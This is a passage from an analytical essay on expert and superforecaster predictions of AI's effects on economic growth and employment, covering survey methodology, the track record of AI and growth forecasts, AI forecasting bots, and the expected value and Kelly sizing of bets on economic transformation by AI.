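which is close to the 2.5% they gave overall. (Group medians need not average out exactly.) Without the rapid scenario, the other two would average 2.4%. Doubling its probability to 28% would raise the total only to 2.7%.

Something close to that second case has happened. In February 2026, FRI put a shorter version of the same questions to a different set of experts, who take part in its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main survey. Both groups forecast growth of 2.5% for the late 2020s.

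The overall forecast therefore depends much less on the 14% chance economists give rapid progress than on the 3.5% growth they expect it to bring. Anyone persuaded by the argument for explosive growth should object mainly to the growth estimate.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about the economics.

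Their method is roughly to pick an economist at random, pick rapid progress or something slower using the stated probabilities, and then draw a growth rate from that economist's forecast for that case. Repeating this many times produces a wide spread of growth rates. They then use the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, to divide the spread among its sources.

| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Participation, 2050 |
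|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about what happens within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about what happens within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread in growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's progress. Both kinds of disagreement are small compared with the uncertainty each economist reports.

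Karger and colleagues also describe two hypothetical forecasters for whom the choice of scenario would matter much more. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Both expect about 2% growth without rapid progress. Differences between the scenarios account for 89% of the spread in this example, compared with 5% among the real economists.

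That comparison also shows the limits of the result. The published figures imply that the economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point more growth than the alternatives. If two of them differ by ten points over the probability of rapid progress, their overall growth forecasts will differ by 0.1 points. Disagreement about AI progress could never explain much of the disagreement about growth among people who think progress has so small an effect. Cunningham was describing a wider debate, which includes people who expect a far larger effect. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may leave out the most extreme beliefs about AI.

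The categories also blur somewhat. Two respondents could both imagine rapid progress, but one might picture excellent software with clumsy robots while the other pictures both working well. The resulting difference in their forecasts would count as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

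*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took the survey, raises a harder problem. He argues that capability and diffusion can't be separated more than about ten years ahead, because sufficiently capable AI could run new companies that replace the slow adopters. An economist who forecasts slow diffusion in 2045 is then implicitly forecasting AI capability too, so the variance calculation attributes to economics some variance that belongs partly to technology. The objection is much weaker for 2030, since new firms would have little time to displace the old ones.

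### When agreement is evidence

Many forecasters are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each forecaster's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The average of *n* forecasts then has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the economists' errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is zero, and averaging 69 forecasts cuts the variance to one sixty-ninth. If ρ is 0.3, averaging those 69 forecasts reduces the variance only as much as averaging about three independent ones, and adding a thousand more economists would barely help. Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of AI and growth, but the survey contains some evidence about it.

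**Independence.** Respondents worked separately but looked at the same material. The GDP question came with a graph of past growth, and Karger and colleagues say that respondents may have relied on it too heavily. The public's median for the late 2020s was 2.4%, almost the same as the economists', and the last point on the graph was also 2.4%. Most members of the public have no particular knowledge of growth economics, so the graph explains this agreement better than shared expertise does. (The recent trend may still be a good forecast.)

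Before giving scenario probabilities, respondents also read the average answers of 361 experts from an earlier panel: 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists' 47.4% for moderate progress is suspiciously close to the panel's average, but they didn't simply copy the panel, since they gave rapid progress 14.0%, not 22.3%.

Economists who have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistake if they learned from the same cases. Most of the economists in the survey will be about right if AI spreads as electricity did, but otherwise most will be wrong in the same direction.

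The economists' agreement differs from a scientific consensus mainly because part of it hasn't been tested. Doctors agree that smoking causes lung cancer because researchers compared patients with healthy people, followed smokers for decades, and watched the risk fall in those who quit. Any of those studies could have come out the other way. Part of the economists' case has faced a similar test, since Comin and Hobijn measured how slowly 15 past technologies spread. But no one has tested whether the pattern holds for a technology that can do the work of adopting itself, so the survey responses on that point are opinions.

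Forecasters herd when they move their stated views towards other people's, often to protect their reputations. An economist who wrongly forecasts 20% growth looks more foolish than one who makes the same mistake as many colleagues by forecasting 2.5%. Economists show little sign of herding on AI progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than about a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Their growth forecasts are closer together, with half between 2% and 3% for the late 2020s, but relying on the same trend line would produce that without herding.

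Economists know more than AI staff about how technologies spread, but less about what AI systems can do. Neither group has seen an economy in which machines do most of the work. Superforecasters have good records, but on shorter-term, more ordinary questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both they and the specialists had underestimated AI's progress on several tests.

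The growth forecast depends little on whose view of AI one trusts, and more on whose view of its economic effects. Combining the AI experts' scenario probabilities with the economists' growth rates still gives an average of 2.6% for the late 2040s, while combining the economists' probabilities with the AI experts' growth rates gives 3.6%. Economists have the better claim to be trusted on economic effects in normal conditions, but nobody has a track record of forecasting them in abnormal ones.

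### Who did not answer

Only 2.5% of the invited experts ended up in the sample. This could bias the results if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't, and the two groups differ visibly. About 57% of the invited economists had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 26% of those who took part. Europeans were overrepresented and highly cited economists underrepresented.

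Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and continent by giving more weight to the underrepresented groups. This lowered the economists' forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario, from 4.0% to 3.5% for growth in the late 2040s and from 58% to 55% for participation. The senior and North American economists therefore seem to expect less growth and fewer people working. Reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how much a person already cares about AI.

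The AI industry sample is the weakest. FRI sent about 2,200 invitations to people in the industry, including some duplicates, and 30 people completed the survey. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* suggests that the employees who see the largest effects from AI may have been the least willing to leave their work for a long questionnaire. This is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, the 5.3% figure understates what people in the industry expect. The opposite bias is also possible, because people with strong views about AI may be more willing to spend a day writing about it.

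LEAP's experts were recruited separately and answered the same questions, so their forecasts partly check the main survey's results. In the rapid-progress scenario, LEAP's economists forecast 4.0% growth for the late 2040s and its AI experts forecast 6.0%. Both figures are somewhat higher than in the main survey, but the gap between the groups is the same. This makes it less likely that the results depend on who happened to reply. Because both surveys used the same scenarios, the comparison can't rule out a problem with the questions.

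### Objections to the questions

Much of the published criticism concerns the question about AI progress, and some of it predates the 2026 survey because LEAP had used the scenarios first. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, pointed out that LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but its report presented the answers as the chance that each scenario would happen, which is a different quantity. FRI corrected the report.

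For the 2026 survey, FRI asked for the probability that a scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030. That fixes the confusion between shares and probabilities. But it still asks for a verdict on the world rather than the state of the world, and the panel might get it wrong. Suppose a respondent thinks that rapid progress has a 5% chance, and that the panel has a 10% chance of misjudging whether it happened. The correct answer is then

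0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%

I doubt many respondents did this calculation, so the economists' 14% is probably close to what they believe. Karger defended the indirect wording, arguing that researchers can eventually score it, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. titotal suggested asking both questions, which seems right.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress. Respondents had no option for a world in which AI hardly improves, which may have biased their answers upwards. One of the LEAP researchers replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario covers anything slower, and that some people thought it had already arrived. The objection is now weaker for software and research, where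 AI in late 2026 is already beyond the slow scenario, but not for household robots. In any case, the economists forecast only 2.0% growth after slow progress, so a still slower option would hardly have changed the overall result.

A more serious objection is that the survey's forecasts are too low. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* suggests that many of them should be about ten times as high. Its author, a superforecaster, gave rapid progress a 49% chance in LEAP and forecast growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. He suspects that respondents imagined AI improving until 2030 and then stopping. The scenarios end in 2030 and don't specify what progress follows in the fifteen years before the late 2040s, so two people could accept the same scenario and assume completely different things about 2045. The published results don't show how many respondents made the assumption he suspects, which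 is a good reason to trust the forecasts for 2030 more than those for 2050.

*Groupthink*, a blog post by a linguist who drafted it with AI, complains that the public had to predict the opinions of imaginary experts for a fraction of the economists' pay. The data offer some support for this complaint. When Karger and colleagues fitted distributions to the 2030 growth forecasts, they had to drop about 38% of the public's forecasts because the numbers contradicted each other, compared with 7% of the economists'. So the public column in the table above deserves less weight than the others.

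### Other polls of economists and AI researchers

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls prominent American economists, and has asked them whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much. FRI also invited the members of this panel, but the final sample includes only two people from FRI's list of well-known economists. The Clark Center's polls are therefore the better guide to what eminent economists think. However, respondents agree or disagree with a statement, so their answers can't distinguish someone who expects 3% growth from someone who expects 10%.

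The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The results of a 2024 round were still to come in October 2025, according to AI Impacts' methods *FAQ*.

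The forecast date moved 13 years in one year, so the consensus is unstable. It also depends heavily on wording. Bouchard notes that replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moved the researchers' median by 69 years. The two words differ slightly in meaning, but if machines could do every task better than people, they could probably do most occupations too. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and showing the range of individual answers, which is less misleading than quoting 2047 alone.

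The choice of respondents matters as much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. A writer can therefore cite a survey with an expert median of either 2030 or 2047.

In 2023, AI researchers thought it about as likely as not that machines would beat people at everything by 2047. Economists, however, expect growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. Both can be right only if such machines arrive late or make surprisingly little difference to growth.

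Shorter-range questions about AI divide the groups more than GDP does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The groups differ by as much as nine years about software but by a tenth of a percentage point about GDP, so they are probably not deriving one forecast from the other.

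### Agreement on the middle and on the extremes

The close agreement in the survey is on median forecasts. Respondents also gave 10th and 90th percentiles for growth and participation under rapid progress, and on these, members of the same group disagreed widely. For growth in the late 2040s, a quarter of the AI experts put their 90th percentile at about 5% or lower, and another quarter put it at about 16% or higher. So even with rapid progress, some experts think growth is unlikely to go much beyond that of the postwar boom, while others see at least a 10% chance of growth fast enough to double the economy about every five years.

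The split over work is even wider. When superforecasters estimated how low labour force participation might fall by 2050 after rapid AI progress, a quarter of them gave a 10th percentile of 54% or more, which would leave most adults in the labour force. Another quarter gave 15% or less. The group's median of 46.8% reflects neither view.

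## How accurate forecasts of AI and of the economy have been

Experts disagree most about extreme outcomes, and their past forecasts are one guide to whom to believe. Since 2022 most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. They have done better on its economic effects, which have so far been small. Official growth forecasts were sometimes too low and sometimes too high around the productivity boom of the 1990s, the nearest recent precedent.

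### What calibration measures

A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. accelxr's *Automated Oracle* makes the same point about a model that answers 50% to every question.

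A useful forecaster also has to tell wet days from dry ones, an ability called discrimination. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table gives the average score of three forecasters in the same city. The sky there looks threatening on a quarter of days, and it rains on 90% of those days and 10% of the others.

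| Forecast on threatening days | Forecast on other days | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Yes | 0.21 |
| 90% | 10% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 60% | 40% | No | 0.18 |

The forecaster in the bottom row is badly calibrated but still more accurate than the one who always says 30%. The reason is that the average score has three parts:

average Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

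Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving the average rate every day, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Distinguishing the two kinds of day lowers the score by 0.12, and giving overly cautious probabilities raises it by 0.09.

Forecasts can be well calibrated overall but biased on one subject, so a person who is well calibrated on elections and sport could still be consistently wrong about AI. *The knowability of the future* examines about a million resolved contracts from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and finds that the prices closely matched how often the events occurred. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) notes that the same research found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

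### Scoring a single surprise

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A forecaster who had given this a 2% chance gets a Brier score of (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96, and one who had given it 10% gets 0.81. The scores are fairly close, although the second forecaster thought the event five times as likely.

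The logarithmic score separates them more. It is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better.

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

When an event happens, the logarithmic score rises by 0.69 for each halving of the probability the forecaster gave it, however small that probability already was. The Brier score can't go above 1, so it barely distinguishes a forecast of 2% from one of 0.1%. That difference matters a great deal for some decisions. An insurer who prices a 2% risk as a 0.1% risk charges a twentieth of the right premium. The drawback of the logarithmic score is that carelessly giving a probability of zero to a single event that then happens ruins an otherwise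 excellent record.

Showing miscalibration takes many forecasts, so a single event cannot show that the 2% forecast was miscalibrated, whichever score one uses. Anyone who gives a 2% chance to each of fifty unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will. One event can still be evidence about which of two forecasters understands the subject better. The strength of that evidence is the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, here five to one.

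### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about threats to humanity and about many nearer and more ordinary developments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by then. It gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that came about:

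| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Average Brier score | 0.82 | 0.58 |

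Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Both groups did much worse than that, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts.

The four misses count more heavily against the forecasters if they were independent. In that case, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500, which would be overwhelming evidence of miscalibration. But all four results came from the same improvement in language models. If a single surprise produced all four, the joint probability could be as high as the lowest individual one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters. A miss that unlikely is embarrassing, but a good forecaster will have a few in a career. The true joint probability is somewhere between these extremes, and nobody can say exactly where.

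All four events happened, so an enthusiast who answered 99% to every question about AI would have scored almost perfectly on this table. A fair test would also include events that did not happen.

Participants in the tournament were too pessimistic about software but much too optimistic about equipment that has to be financed and built. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. The two groups also expected machines to remove 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

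Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters must have done better than the experts on other topics to offset their worse forecasts on AI. Both groups comfortably beat a sample of the educated public. Taken individually, members of both groups did no better than two simple rules: assuming that nothing changes, and extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule.

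The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare disasters that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. GDP growth also usually moves slowly, so a simple rule can forecast it accurately until the year a trend breaks. The result is therefore less reassuring than it first appears for economists who forecast growth near the historical average.

Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw by 2100, so short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run views to trust, though FRI had hoped it would. Questions on labour force participation in rich countries and on software's share of US GDP will resolve in 2030 and provide more evidence.

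### The monthly panel

LEAP, FRI's monthly panel, began asking for forecasts in June 2025, when the recent speed-up in AI was already visible, but its members still underestimated the technology. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days each. The public's median was 50%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the actual score as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average panellist's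 forecast, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved one of them. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluid flow. Two months later, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with Claude. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind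 was about 2054.

In such cases, forecasts with long deadlines score better. If the question resolves as yes on these results, the 10% forecast for 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.81, but the 60% forecast for 2040 gets a respectable 0.16, even though the solutions came 14 years before the deadline.

Panellists also underestimated how much people would use AI, though they probably overestimated how fast use would grow. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But LEAP had given them a starting level of 2% of work hours, from an early version of a study. A later version put the late-2024 level between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. So panellists expected use to double from the 2% they were shown, while it rose by about 40% from the revised midpoint, if the figures are comparable.

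Revenue allows a clearer comparison between forecast and outcome. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July.

Todd gives two reasons for his own misses, and they probably apply to other forecasters. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he picked numbers between the old trend and the new one. The faster pace continued. He also misread test scores. On a steadily improving curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable next step is from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%.

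Tallies made in 2026 somewhat exaggerate the bias toward underestimating AI progress. A question about whether AI will do something by 2030 can resolve as yes at any time but can't resolve as no until 2030 is over, so the early results include a disproportionate number of events that came sooner than expected. Forecasts of test scores for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and they were also too low.

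When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated LEAP's question about AI's effect on society by 2040 after nine months, it found that both experts and superforecasters had raised their forecasts. Revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but a well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If someone raises the same forecast every year and expects to raise it again next year, their current forecast is too low.

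### Predictions that were too bold

Some forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes month by month how AI might go from coding assistant to superintelligence within three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's own writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. That error compares well with the panel's on FrontierMath. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were also only a little too optimistic, and suggests reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months".

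AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven predictions about AI, chosen as the loudest. By September 2026 five had been settled, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions selected this way are a poor sample, but the one that came true was about AI's performance on a test, while two of the four that failed were about AI doing people's jobs.

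### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now forecast about as well as skilled people, at least on short-range questions. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments for bots that use language models to research questions and assign probabilities to the answers. In spring 2026 it compared the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast.

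The professionals beat the bots by 1.25 points per question, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Under the logarithmic score used here, a gap of 20 on a yes-or-no question means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened, and a gap of 1.25 means about 1% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap fell to 0.26 points in the summer round.

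Individual professionals kept more of a lead. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. A team of all 274 summer bots did worse than a smaller team, trailing the professionals by 12 points. Averaging cancels errors only if enough of the forecasters are competent, and the weak bots presumably diluted the good ones.

A second comparison, between AI models and superforecasters, is less secure. It comes from ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In October 2025, FRI's review *How well can large language models predict the future?* still had superforecasters ahead of every model. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives their Brier score at the time as 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better). By July 2026 several systems were statistically level with them, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters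 on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts date from 2024, though, so FRI has to estimate how superforecasters would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing current models with people who made their forecasts two years ago. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but FRI accepts that its estimate gets less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

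Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants are shown the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 entrants scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none had demonstrably beaten it after accounting for the number of entrants. The superforecasters' median was among the entries that came close to beating the price but did not clearly do so. Matching superforecasters on these questions therefore partly means using the market price as well as they do.

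*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, a live contest that doesn't depend on an old baseline. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

These results don't show that an AI system can forecast GDP in 2050. The Metaculus questions resolved within months, and bot builders can learn from hundreds of them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions but lists conditional forecasts among the open problems. Conditional forecasts, such as how fast the economy would grow if AI surpassed people at most tasks, matter most here. They are also hard to score, since nobody learns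 whether one was right unless its condition comes true.

### Growth forecasts and the boom of the 1990s

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for the US Congress, publishes one of the more careful records of official growth forecasts. CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) evaluates the office's two-year and five-year forecasts since 1976 alongside those of the White House and an average of about 50 private forecasters. The five-year record helps judge forecasts for 2030, but five years is only about a fifth of the time to 2050.

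CBO (2025) uses a growth model that combines estimates of how many people will be available to work, how much capital they will have, and how fast total factor productivity (TFP) will rise. Population is fairly predictable. TFP is a more likely source of error because nobody can observe future inventions. A TFP projection therefore has to rely heavily on the recent past, and it will be wrong when technology starts to contribute much more or much less than before.

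That happened in the 1990s. Computers had been spreading through offices for years with little visible gain, and the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they showed up everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In early 1997, CBO projected growth of a little over 2% a year for the coming decade. The economy then grew by more than 4% in every year from 1997 to 2000. By January 2001 CBO had raised its ten-year projection to about 3%, and growth over the next decade averaged less than 2%. It missed the boom, came to believe in it, and then missed its end. (Two recessions account for part of the second error.)

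Some people did better, including Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve. In 1996 he argued that official statistics were missing real gains in productivity, and he resisted raising interest rates for that reason. One call each is too little evidence to judge how well Greenspan or CBO forecasts. The official projections were also single numbers without probabilities, so nobody can use them to measure how well calibrated the profession was.

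The boom was modest compared with the changes debated for AI. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that it raised TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and note that 1992–2001 was the last ten-year period in which US growth averaged more than 3.5%. If official forecasters could miss a change of that size while it was under way, their failure to predict a larger one would be weak evidence that it isn't coming. But their record gives no reason to expect one either, and after 2001 it was the people who believed in a new era who were wrong.

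Official forecasts can also be too high for reasons unrelated to technology. *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*, from the budget watchdog CRFB, follows a White House projection that the economy would grow about 4% a year from 2025 to 2028. Growth was about 2.2% in the 2025 fiscal year, so it would have to average about 4.6% over the remaining three years to meet the projection.

### Whether the errors about AI carry over to the economy

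If forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, they may also be underestimating its economic effects, because growth forecasts depend partly on how capable AI is expected to become. But the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expect even rapid progress to add only about a percentage point to growth, so correcting their capability forecasts alone would change their growth forecasts only slightly.

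The case for a larger correction is that the same habits may affect forecasts of both AI and the economy. Todd chose a forecast between an old trend and a faster new one, and an economist who starts from the postwar average and adjusts a little is doing something similar. Todd also expected a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas, but the gap was narrow. Economists rely on another gap, between what AI can do and what firms gain from it. Revenue, which depends on customers finding AI worth paying for, has exceeded forecasts, as have the test scores.

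By contrast, the one economic forecast that can already be tested has held up. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. The US economy grew at an annualized 0.5% in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.0% in the first quarter of 2026, by CRFB's figures, and at 2.2% and 4.3% in the next two quarters, an average of a little over 2%. Revenue of $100 billion a year is also small compared with an American economy of about $30 trillion. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, AI went from 40% to 94% on FrontierMath and solved the kind of problem that the median researcher in the 2024 survey had not expected it to solve until about 2054. If capability translated directly into output, errors as large as those in the AI forecasts should have been accompanied by at least some error in the growth forecasts.

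The tournament's results on hydrogen and carbon capture support the same side. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* also supports it, comparing AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He used the comparison to explain why he expected driverless cars to spread gradually, city by city and regulation by regulation, even as the technology advanced quickly.

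AI has advanced faster than forecasters expected, so more of its economic effect may be still to come. Sceptics predicted ordinary growth in 2026, but so did people who expect a boom to begin in 2028. If both groups gave ordinary growth the same probability, seeing it happen is no evidence of which group is right. The errors in forecasting AI are good evidence that rapid progress deserves a higher probability than the 10% to 20% economists gave it in the winter of 2025–26. They are much weaker evidence about how fast an economy would grow if that progress occurred, because no forecast of that growth has reached its target date yet.

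## When acting on a forecast is a rational bet

Workers, investors and companies have to act before anyone knows which growth forecasts are right. Whether an action is a good bet depends on the odds, what it costs, what they could gain and how much the money would matter by the time the outcome is known.

### A 10% chance at 20 to 1

Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 20 to 1 that AI will transform the US economy by 2040, under a definition both sides accept. A customer who stakes $1 gets it back with another $20 if the transformation happens, and loses the dollar if it doesn't. At a 10% chance, the average gain, or expected value, is

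0.10 × $20 − 0.90 × $1 = $1.10

The customer will probably lose, but the bet is a good one.

If the true chance is 4%, the same bet loses money on average:

0.04 × $20 − 0.96 × $1 = −$0.16

The bet breaks even at one chance in 21, or about 4.8%. Few people can reliably tell a 4% chance from a 10% chance for an event like this. The median economist gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 10% chance in the main survey by Karger and colleagues and a 20% chance in LEAP. A customer who finds 4% and 10% equally plausible can use the average, 7%, for a single bet, which gives an expected gain of 47 cents.

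The winnings also take 14 years to arrive. At a 10% chance of winning, the customer gets back an average of $2.10 for each dollar staked, a return of 5.4% a year. Anyone who can safely earn more elsewhere would do better to decline. The bookmaker might also be unable to pay, because the upheaval being bet on could bankrupt it.

### How much to stake

A good bet can still ruin someone who stakes too much on it. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their wealth a gambler should stake to make it grow as fast as possible over many bets. With a probability *p* of winning and odds of *b* to 1, the share is

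*p* − (1 − *p*)/*b* = 0.10 − 0.90/20 = 5.5%

The table shows the result for a gambler who makes ten such bets and wins one, the expected number.

| Share of wealth staked each time | Change in wealth after one win and nine losses |
|---|---|
| 1% | +10% |
| 5.5% | +26% |
| 11% | +12% |
| 20% | −33% |

The expected gain per dollar staked is $1.10 in every row. The gambler who stakes 20% of their wealth each time multiplies it by five with the one win, but the nine losses together multiply it by 0.134, so they end with 67% of what they started with.

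The rule gives a good stake only if the probability is accurate. If the chance is 4%, the formula gives a negative number, so the customer should stake nothing. A customer who averages 4% and 10% to get 7% should stake about 2.4% of their wealth, less than half of what a 10% chance would justify.

AI will transform the economy once or not at all, so nobody can make this bet many times. The Kelly rule still suits people who value each doubling of their wealth about equally and who expect to take unrelated risks during their lives.

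### What a dollar is worth afterwards

So far, $20 in a transformed economy counts the same as $20 in an ordinary one. But if AI makes people much richer, they will already have most of what money can buy, and an extra dollar will do less for them. If it is worth a fifth as much, the bet loses even at a 10% chance:

0.10 × $20 × 0.2 − 0.90 × $1 = −$0.50

Whether a value of one-fifth is extreme depends on how fast the worth of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. If that worth is inversely proportional to spending, a person has to become five times as rich for it to fall to a fifth. Economists often assume that it falls faster. With a risk aversion of 3, a common choice in finance, it is inversely proportional to the cube of spending, and becoming 71% richer is enough.

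A worker whose job disappears is in the opposite position. Someone who lives on a wage of $60,000 today might have only $12,000 a year, from savings, in an economy where machines do the work. By the simpler of the two rules, an extra dollar would be worth five times as much to that worker as it is now.

| Customer | Worth of $1 in a transformed economy | Expected gain at a 10% chance | Expected gain at a 4% chance | Chance needed to break even |
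|---|---|---|---|---|
| As well off as before | $1.00 | $1.10 | −$0.16 | 4.8% |
| Much richer | $0.20 | −$0.50 | −$0.80 | 20% |
| Has lost a wage | $5.00 | $9.10 | $3.04 | 1.0% |

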